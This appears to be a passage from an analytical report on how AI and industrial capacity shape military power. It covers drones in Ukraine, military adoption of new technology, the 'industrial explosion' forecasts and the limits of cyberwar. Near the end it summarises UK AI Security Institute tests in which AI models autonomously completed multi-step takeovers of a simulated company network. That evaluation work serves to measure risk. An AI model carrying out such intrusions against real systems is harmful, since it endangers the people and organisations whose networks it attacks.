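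Precise mass has allowed Ukraine to keep up with a larger opponent but has not given it an overwhelming advantage, partly because Russia can make cheap drones as well. Ukrainian intelligence expects Russia to produce 7.3 million small drones in 2026, AviationPros reports. Bondar expects about as many from Ukraine.

Horowitz and Schwartz expect cheap weapons to complement submarines, stealthy aircraft and other expensive weapons, which can survive because they are hard to find. Few countries can build these expensive weapons, and Horowitz does not claim that cheap ones are enough to defeat a major power. The two views therefore disagree mostly about how much denial and punishment matter, and how many countries can achieve them.

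The more serious objection is that these forces depend on foreign suppliers. Ukraine still relies on Chinese components, the Houthis rely on Iranian technology, and Russia's Shahed factory uses Chinese supplies. A country that fights with imported parts can continue only while its suppliers keep selling them or smugglers can bring them in. Ukraine's success is therefore good evidence that a country can gain military power this way if China tolerates its war, but much weaker evidence that a country at war with China could.

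## Third view: the armed forces' ability to absorb AI is the narrowest point

The first two views concern how a country gets its weapons. The third view holds that the harder problem comes after delivery, when the armed forces have to change their training, rules and organisation to use those weapons. On this view, a country could have an excellent AI model and warehouses full of drones and still gain little military power.

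### Money and reorganisation as separate hurdles

Horowitz, whose idea of precise mass supports the second view, also developed the main theory behind the third. He argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and has to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Adoption capacity is a military's ability to meet both requirements.

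The cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* suggest that rich states tend to adopt a military innovation first when money is the main obstacle, and newer organisations tend to lead when the main obstacle is reorganisation. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but need little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and other states. Suicide bombing costs little, but an armed group has to reorganise itself around attacks that kill its own members. Al-Qaeda did so, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, did not.

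Aircraft carriers are difficult on both counts. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used its aircraft mainly to find targets for battleships, the ships its admirals knew best. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. According to Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. The Soviet Union was one of the largest arms producers in history, so its failure is good evidence that industry alone is not enough.

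Horowitz expects some military uses of AI to be much easier to adopt than others. Project Maven, an American programme that began by using AI to search drone video, helped analysts with work they already did and threatened nobody's career. Replacing crewed fighters with swarms of cheap drones would change which skills an air force values and whom it promotes. His example of resistance to this kind of change is the X-47B, an American drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The military never paid to produce it, and he blames bureaucratic politics.

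In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argues that the more reorganisation AI requires, the more the balance of power could shift and the greater the risk to a leading military such as America's. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, could gain from this, because AI would let them buy machines to make up for a shortage of recruits.

The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because it is hard to know how flexible an organisation is until it has tried to change. Horowitz used age to measure the flexibility of terrorist groups, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics on H-Diplo, an academic forum on international history, replied that size is a better measure. If larger national armed forces are also more rigid, the United States and China would both start at a disadvantage.

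### How armies and navies took up electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and bring most of their benefits only after other things change to suit them. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. In the United States this took until the 1920s, about four decades after the first major electrical inventions.

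Militaries were also slow to adopt electricity. The benefits came from many undramatic uses, such as searchlights, telegraphs, radio and systems that let a ship fire its guns together, rather than from the electric rays that popular writers at the time imagined could destroy whole armies. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet could aim and fire all its guns from one central position.

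Part of the delay came from officers who did not want to change. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it. Captains had been masters of their ships when out of contact with land, and they saw radio as a threat to that authority. Militaries also needed far more electricians and engineers. Britain set up a corps in 1942 to maintain electrical and mechanical equipment, and it had 158,000 members by May 1945.

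Russia's experience before the First World War suggests that a determined military cannot do all this alone. The Russian armed forces jammed Japanese radio as early as 1904, trained scientists and sponsored electrical research. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported critical components, which it could not replace when the war cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. German commanders learned Russian marching orders from poorly protected messages, and their forces took 100,000 prisoners.

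Russia's general backwardness could also explain this failure, so Ding and Dafoe compared Russian submarines with British ones. The gap was much smaller than in electrification. Running submarines required a fairly small group of specialists, whereas electrification required skilled people throughout the armed forces and a civilian industry to train them.

Ding and Dafoe infer that AI will probably favour militaries that can draw on a wide base of AI engineers at home, and that a few star researchers would not be enough. This contradicts Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. They also argue that if AI takes as long as electricity did, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s, some four decades after the breakthroughs of the early 2010s.

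The date is much less certain than the argument about skills, because it relies on a single historical case and the two authors accept that countries may now adopt new technologies faster. Unlike electricity, AI can also write software and help train its users. The argument about skills fits Ukraine better, since the country's drone industry recruited from a large civilian software industry. That argument also means that the third view partly overlaps with the first, because civilian companies train many of the people a military needs.

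### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examined the same problem in today's American military, using autonomous drones as his test case. He drew on his own experience and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. Interviews are good for finding obstacles but poor for measuring the delay each one causes, so his list of eight barriers is best read as unranked.

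| Barrier | Example | What a total war would do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Bring money and talent, though the hardest problems might remain |
| Culture | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Overcome resistance after a slow start |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for one small attack drone | Speed up decisions |
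| Politics | Congress blocked the retirement of an ageing surveillance drone | Remove most resistance early |
| Industry | The United States lacks substitutes for Chinese parts | Raise output, but leave missing parts and high labour costs |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six years of tests and development after its first flight | Shorten tests, but leave a minimum standard |
| Integration | Units received drones without guidance on how to fight with them | Add urgency, but leave a slow and complex task |
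| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Speed up some approvals, but leave people in charge |

Steckler has experienced the cultural barrier himself. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and a commander told him that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone that took longer to launch than an Apache and could not fly in the same weather. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. Yet in 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing, which the Army continued until 2025.

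The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. The programme ran into several barriers at once, and by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, which required the programme to use existing contracts, and a committee from the services chose the aircraft.

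Steckler thinks weak manufacturing was partly to blame for Replicator's shortfall, so the shortfall supports both the first view and the third. Replicator also came without doctrine, a military's official guidance on how to fight, for the new drones. That failure was purely organisational, and several thousand more Switchblades would not have fixed it.

Without doctrine and training, troops may also refuse to use a system that works. A defence official told Steckler that while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in 2024, the captain of one warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about relying on it in combat. The captain may well have been right to wait.

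### What faster targeting changed

Maven has grown from a tool for searching video into the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces choose and process targets. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that image recognition raised the number of targets these forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. If these figures are right, a large military at peace with its main rivals increased its output on an important task at least fiftyfold in under ten years. Horowitz's theory would lead us to expect such a rapid gain, because Maven improved work the military already did, but Ding and Dafoe's comparison with electricity would not.

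American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, or 7 per cent of what Maven could reportedly process. The two figures may not count targets in the same way, but the difference is so large that processing was probably no longer the main limit. The main limit could have been the supply of aircraft and weapons, the time commanders needed to approve strikes, or the number of targets worth hitting. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

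Approval to fire can take longer than all the steps AI speeds up. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Equipment had improved by then, so stricter rules probably caused the longer wait. If software cuts the time to find a target from 20 minutes to one, but approval takes an hour, the whole process shrinks only from 80 minutes to 61.

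### Why Ukraine still trains so many pilots

Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even though many of its drones had some AI guidance. Steckler explains that people still fly better than the available autonomous systems, which struggle with smoke, decoys and unfamiliar ground. Soldiers say that a new FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. If all 50,000 pilots trained for that long, Ukraine would need instructors and ranges for about 12,500 trainees at any one time. It has more than 30 training centres. By comparison, the US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year.

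AI could still make training less important. If software can fly the last part of an attack, a less skilled pilot may do almost as well as an expert. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. For now, AI seems to make each pilot more useful, but the strikes are still not very precise and every drone needs at least one pilot.

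### How well China's armed forces absorb new weapons

Steckler could draw on his own service and on interviews with American officials, but outsiders rarely get similar access to the Chinese military. The clearest evidence of its difficulties is from 2018, when Horowitz wrote that the Chinese navy was only just becoming competent at aircraft carrier operations after two decades of work. It needed those years of practice despite China's enormous shipbuilding industry. The example shows that China can be slow to master complex operations but keeps trying until it succeeds.

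China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has less recent combat experience to learn from. Horowitz thinks data from America's many wars will be more useful for training military AI than the data China can collect about its large population. But the United States has wasted some of this advantage. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said the service captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produced.

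Steckler believes China has invested in the means to spread new technology through its armed forces, the step that the United States and its allies find hardest. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. It might also benefit from having less to give up. When dreadnoughts, a much more powerful type of battleship, made older ships obsolete in the early twentieth century, Germany gained on Britain partly because it had no large old fleet to replace. Cheap drones could help China in the same way if they make carriers and crewed fighters less useful.

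This evidence is too weak to show whether China or the United States would absorb AI faster. If organisation is the narrowest point, China's lead in manufacturing is a poor guide to how much military power it would gain from AI.

### Small countries can adopt faster under threat

Ukraine's adoption of drones suggests that large powers have no advantage even if the third view is right. Before 2022, Ukraine's military took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It now takes as little as two weeks. Over a three-year war, a military that needs 18 months for each approval could approve two designs in succession, while one that needs two weeks could approve 78, although no manufacturer would have that many worthwhile changes. Speed matters because Russian jamming can make a design useless within weeks.

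Ukraine can work this quickly partly because FPV drones are cheap enough to abandon when they fail. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. The United States has more money for testing but also more reason to be careful, because its military buys expensive systems and expects to use them for many years. In peacetime, fielding a bad weapon can end an officer's career, while fielding a good one two years late usually has little consequence for anyone.

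Ukraine's military leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, because both seemed too primitive. They changed their minds when the alternative was losing more territory. The threat that armed forces face seems to explain their adoption of new technology better than their size or national culture does.

But some weapons are hard to absorb even under threat. The United States agreed to send Ukraine F-16 fighters in May 2023, and top pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently, and pilot errors led to crashes during that time. Ukraine's military took well over a year to make good use of the jets, though it had needed only weeks to approve a cheap drone.

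Denial relies heavily on weapons that small units can learn to use quickly, so a small country under threat may adopt AI for that purpose faster than a superpower at peace. Defeating a major power would require aircraft, ships, missiles and ground forces to work together over long distances. Few countries have practised this, and no country can learn it in two weeks.

### Organisations can change faster than factories

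Supporters of the first view can reply that organisational barriers are temporary. An army under attack can rewrite its rules, promote different people and retrain its troops within months, but it cannot build a magnet industry in that time. After Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States created the War Production Board, with broad powers over industry, within weeks. Ukraine rewrote its approval process but still depends on Chinese components.

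Steckler's predictions mostly support this reply, because he expects a total war to weaken political, bureaucratic and cultural barriers most. But he also expects integration to stay difficult, and American history supports that expectation. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had strong public support early on, yet the Army and Marine Corps did not begin serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine for several years. Mine-resistant vehicles also arrived years late, and hundreds of people died because of the delay. Neither war threatened the survival of the United States, so the urgency felt at the front did not spread to those at home.

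The reply is therefore strongest for a country fighting for survival in a war long enough for it to learn. In a short war, the country would have to fight with its existing training and doctrine, and poor organisation could waste even a large stock of drones. The longer the war lasts, the more likely it is that parts and factories will set the limit rather than the armed forces' habits.

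## Fourth view: advanced AI would build the industry its holder lacks

Supporters of the fourth view reject an assumption behind the first three, that factories will take years to build however good AI becomes. They think that once AI can operate machines as well as people do, robots could build factories that make more robots without human workers. Physical output would then grow very fast, which they call an industrial explosion, and a country with advanced AI and little industry would not stay short of industry for long.

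Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how very advanced AI might change the world. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over thinking work first and physical work later. A company can run millions of copies of a model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots after perfecting one. Even so, they think that if the industrial explosion is fast, the country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

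### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that a model can follow what they do and correct them as they go. The two authors estimate that this would make the average worker about twice as productive. Better-run firms would add a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs would add another factor of two:

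2 × 3 × 2 = 12

They round this to about ten, but even that is probably too high for a country that has to use its existing factories. The factor of three compares top firms with average ones. Top firms may be ahead partly because they have better workers or newer machines, so the multiplication could count some gains twice.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much lower figures in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. The inputs in his measure include machines and materials as well as labour, and a country with little industry lacks the machines and materials.

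In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network could reproduce everything in it, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines might double in number in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Nanotechnology is much more speculative than robot factories, and the military argument does not depend on it.

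Growth would also speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. The two authors expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each and the next three took half a year each, there would be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years.

### How long robots would take to double

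How much this view matters for military power depends on the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both assuming today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

Their first method compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of the factories themselves. They say American manufacturing added $2.6 billion in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both amounts should be in trillions. Binder, who also uses data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing cannot own a mere five-thousandth of that. The slip does not change the result, because only the ratio matters:

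5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

At a constant rate of output, American manufacturing would therefore need about two years to reproduce its own capital. If the new factories started work immediately, their output would shorten this to about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could make the process another two to four times faster, which brings their estimate to a year or less. However, manufacturers also make food and medicine, which cannot be used to build factories, and they rely on mines and power stations that these figures leave out.

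The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much work by running day and night, and expert AI control could double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then raise this to between one and two years, because robots multiplying that fast would need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Finally, they lower it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

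The two methods agree only after large adjustments that rest on judgement. The main text gives about a year, but the appendix ends by suggesting "a few years", so the range is wider than the headline estimate implies.

### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from much more detailed data, the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. One entry might give the amount of electricity that aluminium smelters buy. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

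The calculation needs two sets of numbers. A is the inputs used per unit of output, such as the steel that goes into a car. B is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, such as the presses and buildings of the car plant. With many industries, A and B are square tables of numbers, or matrices. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, its fastest steady growth rate is:

g = 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B

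I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The term (I − A)⁻¹ converts a finished product into all the output required to make it, including the steel in a machine and the coal used to make the steel. Multiplying by B gives the capital needed to produce that output. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a mix of goods without changing its proportions. Here the largest eigenvalue is the number of years an economy with the best mix for growth would need to copy its own capital at constant output.

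With a single industry, the formula is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and needs 70 cents of capital, so A = 0.5 and B = 0.7:

λ = 0.7 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.4 years

g = 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71 a year

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or 0.69 / 0.71 ≈ 0.97 years. It is shorter than 1.4 years because new machines start making more machines before the copy is complete. Binder also subtracts the output needed to replace worn-out capital. If replacement takes 5 cents of every dollar, the surplus falls from 50 cents to 45, and the doubling time rises to about 13 months.

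A second invented example shows how one industry can hold back the rest. Suppose that all capital consists of machines. To deliver $1 of finished machines a year, the economy has to make $2 of machines, half of which it uses up as parts, and 20 cents of electricity. Each dollar of machine output needs 50 cents of capital, and each dollar of electricity needs $3:

λ = (2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.6 years

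The economy doubles in about 13 months. If power stations needed twice as much capital, λ would rise to 2.2 years and the doubling time to 18 months, although electricity is less than a tenth of total output.

Binder finds that the real American economy could double its output roughly every year if AI and robots could do all the work people do now and production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. Growth is much slower today because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They have little reason to build many more factories, since nobody would be free to work in them.

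The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives similar results for other rich countries, from about 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. Binder leaves out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. If these estimates are right, the countries would differ more in how much industry they started with and when they got the AI than in how fast they could grow.

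Growth could be faster still if factories changed their methods. Without people, they would not need offices or driver's cabs. They could also use cheap machines that wear out quickly, or return to older methods that required more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that such changes would bring the doubling time to four to eight months.

### What a head start is worth

Binder concludes from this that a state with few people but an automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without one, and that a two-year head start would give four times the production. The factor of four is correct for two countries that start out equal, because output that doubles every year quadruples in two.

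A smaller country first has to make up the difference in size:

lead needed = doubling time × log₂(rival's base / own base)

An AI holder that starts with a tenth of its rival's industrial base and doubles that base every year needs a lead of about 3.3 years just to match the rival.

| Starting base compared with rival's | Lead needed, doubling every year | Lead needed, doubling every two years |
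|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 year | 2 years |
| A quarter | 2 years | 4 years |
| A tenth | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| A hundredth | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

These figures assume that the rival's output stays constant until it gets the same AI, then grows as fast as the first holder's. From then on, the ratio of the two countries' outputs stays fixed, so if the first holder has only drawn level by that point, it never pulls ahead.

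Current leads in AI are much shorter than this. If output doubled every year, the four-month lead of closed models over open-weight ones would give a country only 26 per cent more output. A country with a tenth of its rival's industry would end up with about an eighth. The lead could be longer for AGI if the first company or government to develop it kept it secret.

### Why the first doubling would be slow

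An economy can double every year only if it already makes the right mix of products. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates, machinery accounts for 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent in the United States today. American industry would have to change its whole mix before it could grow that fast.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows this change industry by industry while keeping living standards constant. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start from a low level. Electricity would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

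Starting from today's economy, a two-year lead would therefore give a country less than 1.4 times its rival's electricity, not four times. At a steady growth rate, electricity would reach 1.4 times its starting level halfway through the four years, but actual growth would be slower at first. A country with a tenth of its rival's electricity would need a lead of roughly seven to eight years to catch up.

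The leader might gain an advantage in weapons sooner, since weapons need machinery and metal. But machines used to make drones can't make more machines at the same time. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, growing to 2.3 times its original size over two years instead of four times. The leader would have to choose between arming now and being much stronger later, and a frightened rival might attack before then.

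A country needs surprisingly little industry to begin, according to a simpler calculation by Binder. If investors put 13 per cent of American output into an automated sector, the whole economy would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it would take about twelve. An investment 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector doubles about once a year, and seven doublings multiply its output by 128.

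This is the best argument that AI could build an industry its holder lacks. But the automated sector in the example can buy its first machines from the large American economy around it. A country that makes no machine tools would have to import them and depend on the sellers until its own factories could make them. The results for other rich countries also assume that each country makes everything for itself, which few small countries come close to doing.

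### How many robots there are now

The robot industry is still growing far more slowly than this view requires. In May 2025 Davidson and Hadshar wrote that the most recent doubling of the world's robots had taken six years and that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

In Binder's modelled build-out, the number of robots grows from 100,000 to more than 20 million by about the fourth year, doubling roughly every six months. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. The estimate gives his figures some support, but both are forecasts of a boom that would begin only once robots were good enough to replace workers.

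Prices vary widely because the robots differ in size and most companies make few of them. Davidson and Hadshar gave a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for humanoids in 2025. According to Binder, the child-sized G1 from the Chinese company Unitree costs about $13,500, while Tesla reportedly hopes to cut the price of its adult-sized robot, Optimus, to $20,000. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, though this assumes the robot can do the job.

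Binder's own tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggest that growth would be significantly slower if robots and chips were ten times as expensive, although he claims it would not. At today's factory hours, output would double every 2.1 years instead of every 1.2, so a two-year lead would multiply it by 1.9 instead of 3.2.

### China might lose the race to AGI and win the industrial one

If a large industrial base is worth years of head start, the first country to develop AGI may not gain the most from it. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. One possible reason is that their governments can order companies to build and override local opposition to new plants.

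China would also start with a larger manufacturing sector, at least one and a half times the size of America's. If American output doubled every year, the United States would need a lead of about seven months to catch up, but if output grew only as fast as electricity does in Binder's build-out, the lead would need to be more than two years.

If the American lead in AGI were 93 days, the lag Raschka found for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the United States would reach only about four-fifths of China's output in that time, even if its own output doubled every year.

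China might grow slightly faster as well. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked about this, Binder replied that he could not find reliable Chinese data but expected somewhat faster growth, because China's economy relies more on labour. Free labour is worth more to an economy that uses a lot of it. Unlike a head start, a difference in growth rates keeps widening the gap. If China's economy doubled every 11 months and that of the United States every 12, five years of growth would increase the size of China's economy relative to the American one by 37 per cent.

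In their conversation, Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. This seems too strong as a general rule. China already has at least one and a half times America's manufacturing output but isn't decades ahead in military technology. The rule is more plausible if AI does the research and a larger economy can run many more AI researchers, laboratories and tests.

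China's advantage would also depend on getting AGI soon after the United States and having enough chips to run it. If the United States kept AGI to itself for several years, it would have the industrial head start instead.

### Objections to the industrial explosion

Many physical jobs require dexterity that robots still lack, which is why Lavelle expected factories to remain a bottleneck. Binder thinks the main problem has been control, not hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate, so machines can do skilled work if something intelligent controls them. AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too.

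He may well be right about AGI, but he also says current systems are not close to it. Davidson and Hadshar expect a delay even after AI masters thinking work, because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. Until robots catch up, an AI holder would still need human workers and the factories it already had.

In Binder's model, construction delays and shortages of materials slow growth but do not stop it. Each row of the table adds an obstacle to those above it. The figures come from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and all of them assume that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency.

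| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and chips | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Households consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The delays in the fourth row average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If buildings took two years to become useful, that delay alone would raise the doubling time from 11 months to 17. The same delay loses more output when growth is faster, because the materials stuck in an unfinished factory could have gone into machines that were already making more machines.

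Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so poorer ores would not slow the economy much. Oil is the exception, since Binder estimates that reserves would be largely exhausted once the economy had grown fourfold. With solar or nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, the doubling time would be about 17 to 18 months. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned this, Binder agreed that it was not enough.

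These estimates are about the whole economy's access to materials, not any one country's access during a war. A country without its own copper or lithium would still have to buy them abroad, even if the world had plenty.

Chips could be a tighter limit. Another reader argued that factories for the most advanced chips might take too long to expand, however much investors spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he accepted that his model might miss a shortage within a larger industry. That possibility matters more here than chips' share of capital, because a few specialised suppliers can hold up production even if what they make is cheap, as drone makers have already found with magnets.

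Economists make a more general version of this objection. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American growth data to argue that "weak links" limit how much growth automation can bring. This idea resembles the weakest-link model of military force. Their work is at an early stage, and they warn that the numbers will change.

Binder answers that output could still grow a lot even if a few jobs needed humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, that would take more than four years, which he thinks is probably long enough to automate the last task. His answer works well if most people can learn the task, but it is less convincing if the task requires years of training, as some chip manufacturing does.

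Governments might also refuse to allow such rapid growth. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it, but he thinks competition would make a ban unstable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. This is a good reason to doubt that every country would hold back for decades, but a weaker reason to expect explosive growth within a few years, because even governments that want the factories have to approve land use, power lines and mines.

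All these calculations assume full automation, and its likelihood is a separate question. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

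## Fifth view: cyberattack and new weapon designs can replace mass production

Supporters of the fourth view expect an AI holder with little industry to build more, but supporters of the fifth think it might not need much. Some of them argue that software alone can disable an opponent by shutting down the networks its forces, power stations and government depend on. Others argue that AI-led research could produce a few weapons so advanced that the number of weapons each side has stops mattering.

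These claims need separate evidence because they affect the industrial filter differently. If software alone is enough, factories hardly limit military power. If the advantage comes from advanced weapons, their owner still needs a factory, though perhaps a much smaller one.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Some of the best public measurements of how well AI can carry out a cyberattack by itself come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated company network of about 20 computers with deliberate weaknesses. To take over the network, a model must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

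In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

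However, the model started with access to these networks, faced no security staff or defensive software, and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add active defenders to future tests. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tests with active defenders, because simpler tests are now too easy for AI agents.

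An invented example shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attacker's chance of avoiding them every time is:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

A model that completes 60 per cent of undefended attempts would then succeed in only about 12 per cent. If the defenders had a 1 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each step, the model would succeed in about 43 per cent of attempts. Repeated attempts would also help less than they do in a simulation, because defenders can learn from a failed attack which weakness to fix.

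### Cyberattacks in the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested cyberattacks against real defenders for more than four years. Russian military intelligence disrupted a satellite network run by the company Viasat an hour before Russian troops crossed the border in February 2022. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later agreed that there was no information that the attack had affected military communications.

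Russia could not keep up the level of effort it put into the attack on Viasat. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, found that Russia's disruptive cyberattacks fell sharply in number and impact within several weeks. Many targeted communications, electricity and transport, which Russia was also bombing. In almost every category of target, physical weapons seem to have done at least a hundred times as much damage.

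Some Western officials thought outside analysts were underestimating Russia's hackers. In April 2022 two NATO intelligence officials called cyber operations Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. The operations could have fit that description without achieving much, since Russia had just given up its attempt to take Kyiv.

Later evidence mostly supports Bateman. In *The war that redefined cyber war*, Torres-Soriano (2026) examined incidents reported by Ukraine's computer emergency team and concluded that Russian cyberattacks were numerous but "strategically marginal". Even the most destructive attacks had only temporary, local effects, while physical strikes on similar targets caused permanent damage. Small Wars Journal also found no meaningful battlefield effect from cyber operations in Ukraine, the war between Israel and Hamas, or the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran.

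Russia now seems to use hacking mainly to support its missiles. Ukrainian officials say that Russian hackers inside energy companies' networks map facilities, follow repair crews and check what a strike has destroyed, according to The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026). One of them, Natalia Tkachuk, said Russia had found it much easier to destroy infrastructure with missiles.

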